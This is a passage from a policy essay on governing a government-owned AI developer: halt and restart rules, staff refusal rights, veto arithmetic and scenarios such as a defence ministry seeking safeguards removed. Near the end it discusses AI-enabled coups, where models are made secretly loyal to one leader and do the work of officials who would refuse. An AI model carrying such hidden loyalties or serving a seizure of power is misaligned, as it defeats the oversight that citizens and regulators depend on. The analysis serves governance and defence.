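A member of the safety staff could stop work for a day, and managers could stop it for longer. A halt ordered by the owner would end after 30 days unless the regulator extended it. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly would let only an independent body extend an emergency stop. A halt ordered by the regulator could last until the developer had fixed the problem, but the developer could appeal to a court.

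Restarting requires more people to agree than halting does, because the pressure to restart is strong and whoever ordered the halt may be the only person defending it. This stricter rule applies only after a serious incident or a halt by the regulator. As in the draft golden share, managers could still end their own precautionary pauses.

The owner's directions would follow the same pattern. An order to stop would take effect at once, and the owner would have to publish it within 30 days. If the owner wanted the developer to accept more risk, it could only ask the board in writing to reconsider, and the board would publish the request with its answer. Some orders are hard to classify. For example, withdrawing a model that helps banks detect break-ins sounds cautious but could leave the banks more exposed. The regulator could cancel such an order within the same 30 days.

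Staff would have the right to refuse work that they reasonably believed could cause a catastrophe, even if the board had approved it. The developer could still give the task to somebody else. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that US law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for an AI risk that experts dispute. She suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a disaster less likely. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also let the outside supervisor, but not the public, see the names of staff who objected.

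Under the proposed rule for secret work, a government may classify what a record contains but never the fact that it exists. For example, the public might learn only that the board approved a change to a defence model on 3 May, over one objection. A regulator with security clearance would see the rest, and a parliamentary committee should too.

### A release the safety team opposes

Suppose the government has promised schools a new programming model by September. The developer's safety team finds that pupils can easily get it to write malicious software, and wants three more months. The education minister wants the model on time.

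Under the allocation in the table, the minister can't order the release, but he can persuade the chief executive to propose it. The board would then receive both the proposal and the safety team's objection. If the board agreed with the team, the model would stay inside the company. If it thought the team was too cautious, it could approve the release, and the regulator would then also have to decide. The safety team can't block the model for three months by itself, which is probably right because a cautious team can also be wrong.

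The arrangement fails if the minister can replace the people responsible for a decision before they make it. A new chief executive could cut the safety team's budget and send the regulator fewer test results. Fixed terms would protect the board, but they would be harder to justify for a chief executive, who may need replacing for ordinary reasons such as poor performance. The regulator would therefore need to run some tests itself. Even then, parliament could pass a law allowing the release, as Canada's parliament did to let the Chalk River reactor restart.

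### A release the owner opposes

Suppose the chief executive, the board and the regulator all support a release, but the minister objects. He halts the release in writing, and the regulator then has 30 days to decide whether his reasons justify a longer delay.

If the intelligence services learn that a criminal group plans to use the model against hospitals, the minister can show the regulator the evidence and will probably get the halt extended. If he dislikes the model because it gives unflattering answers about the government, he has no safety reason for an extension, and the halt will lapse.

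A 30-day halt may be all a minister needs if there is an election in three weeks. He could also order another halt as soon as the first one ended, so the law should allow him only one for each model unless he has new evidence. He could still time that one halt to suit the election. Removing the owner's right to order halts would prevent that, but a minister with an urgent warning would then depend entirely on a regulator that might be slow to act.

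The minister would also have to halt internal use separately, and he might not know enough about the developer's work to think of it.

### A defence ministry wants the safeguards removed

In the last dispute, the defence ministry asks for a version of the model that will find and exploit flaws in foreign computer systems. The ministry is a customer, but it is part of the same government as the developer's owner. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard a defence ministry can press even a company its government doesn't own.

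The operator can refuse to propose the change. If it proposes the change, the board and the regulator must both consent. They might approve a version for 50 named specialists on a closed network, with a record of every use, but refuse one for the whole armed forces. The ministry could propose such terms itself, since it also has reason to fear that its staff will misuse or leak the model.

The customer might instead ask for the model's weights and remove the safeguards itself. The table lists a transfer of weights as a separate decision that needs three consents, so the weights wouldn't be easy to get. But the owner's consent adds little protection when the owner and the customer answer to the same prime minister, so protection would depend mainly on the board and the regulator.

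The table doesn't help decide whether the government should do what it is planning. A board of technical experts could find a model safe because it is secure, reliable and under full control, even if it helps officials read the private messages of millions of citizens. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep her board out of strategic questions because she fears giving it too much power, though she admits that it isn't always clear which questions are strategic. Courts and parliament would have to judge the purpose of the government's plans, which they can't do unless they know about it.

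War would strain the arrangement further, because the board and the regulator might take weeks to decide. They could approve an emergency version in advance and review its use afterwards, but they would have to trust the ministry not to call every urgent request an emergency.

### Too many vetoes, and rivals who don't wait

Under the allocation in the table, any of four parties can block a release: the operator must propose it, the board and the regulator must agree, and the owner must not stop it. Suppose each party mistakenly blocks one safe model in ten and passes half of the dangerous ones. If they err independently, about 66% of safe models and 6% of dangerous ones would be released. With two parties, the figures would be 81% and 25%.

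Losing a third of the safe models is a large loss, and a country might reasonably refuse to accept it if dangerous models were rare or did modest harm. The protection may also be weaker than these figures suggest, because the four parties wouldn't be truly independent. If they all relied on the operator's tests, all four would probably miss any danger those tests missed. Separate testing by the regulator might therefore add more safety than another veto.

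Deadlines would reduce the delay. A high threshold for what counts as a dangerous model would too, because most new models would then need no outside consent. But a high threshold is risky, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem. A developer with a two-week lead can't complete a two-month review without falling behind, though one with a six-month lead could. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single national project could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic company would ignore it, but that standard wouldn't bind a competitor in another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that binding stops take effect only once enough developers have signed up. This protects the first to sign, but no developer is bound until enough others join.

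The objection is strongest if the rival really is close and less careful. A government has reasons to believe this even when it isn't true. Many Manhattan Project scientists later thought that exaggerated fears of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. An owner that cites a rival as a reason to hurry should therefore have to show the board and the regulator evidence from analysts who don't work for the developer.

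### When one person fills every post

The most serious objection to dividing safety decisions among four decision-makers is that it offers no protection if one person controls them all. A head of government may choose the minister who holds the shares, the members of the board and the head of the regulator, and those appointees may in turn appoint people who agree with them. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince already chairs both HUMAIN and the fund that launched it. In the United States, the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* might let the president dismiss the members of an AI safety regulator.

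In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why this may matter more for AI than for reactors or steelworks. A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems could do much of their work without refusing. The risk of a coup grows if developers make those systems loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, or if only a small group can use the most capable models.

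The right of staff to refuse dangerous work, one of the protections in the table, matters much less if the chief executive can give that work to a model. A law could treat any change in whose orders a model follows as the removal of a safeguard, which would need consent from the board and the regulator. Independent testers would also have to look for hidden loyalties, and they might not find them.

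Hastings-Woodhouse largely leaves the concentration of power out of her paper, although her proposed geopolitics division would plan for an attempted coup within the project. She would let the president halt training but not restart it alone. This limit is useful because being able only to stop a model would be of little help in seizing control of a country. But the president would also nominate the board if Congress followed the precedents she cites. One of these is the American nuclear safety board, where the Senate must confirm the five members and no more than three may belong to the same party.

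Splitting up the appointments would help more. Parliament could choose some board members and a scientific academy could choose others, with terms ending in different years. The allied governments in Belfield's proposal would provide another check, since a president can't dismiss the Dutch government. These measures wouldn't stop a leader willing to ignore the law, but they would force him to break it openly while other people still had the authority, and perhaps the means, to switch the models off.

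A chief executive with the only copy of a very capable model could misuse it too, so private ownership doesn't remove the danger. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively conclude that merging the West's projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several developers can watch each other, and a government that took control of one wouldn't have the only advanced models. They would also race each other, which is the problem a single project is meant to solve. A government that owns one developer could keep this check by leaving the others independent and not giving its own developer a special right to the best chips.
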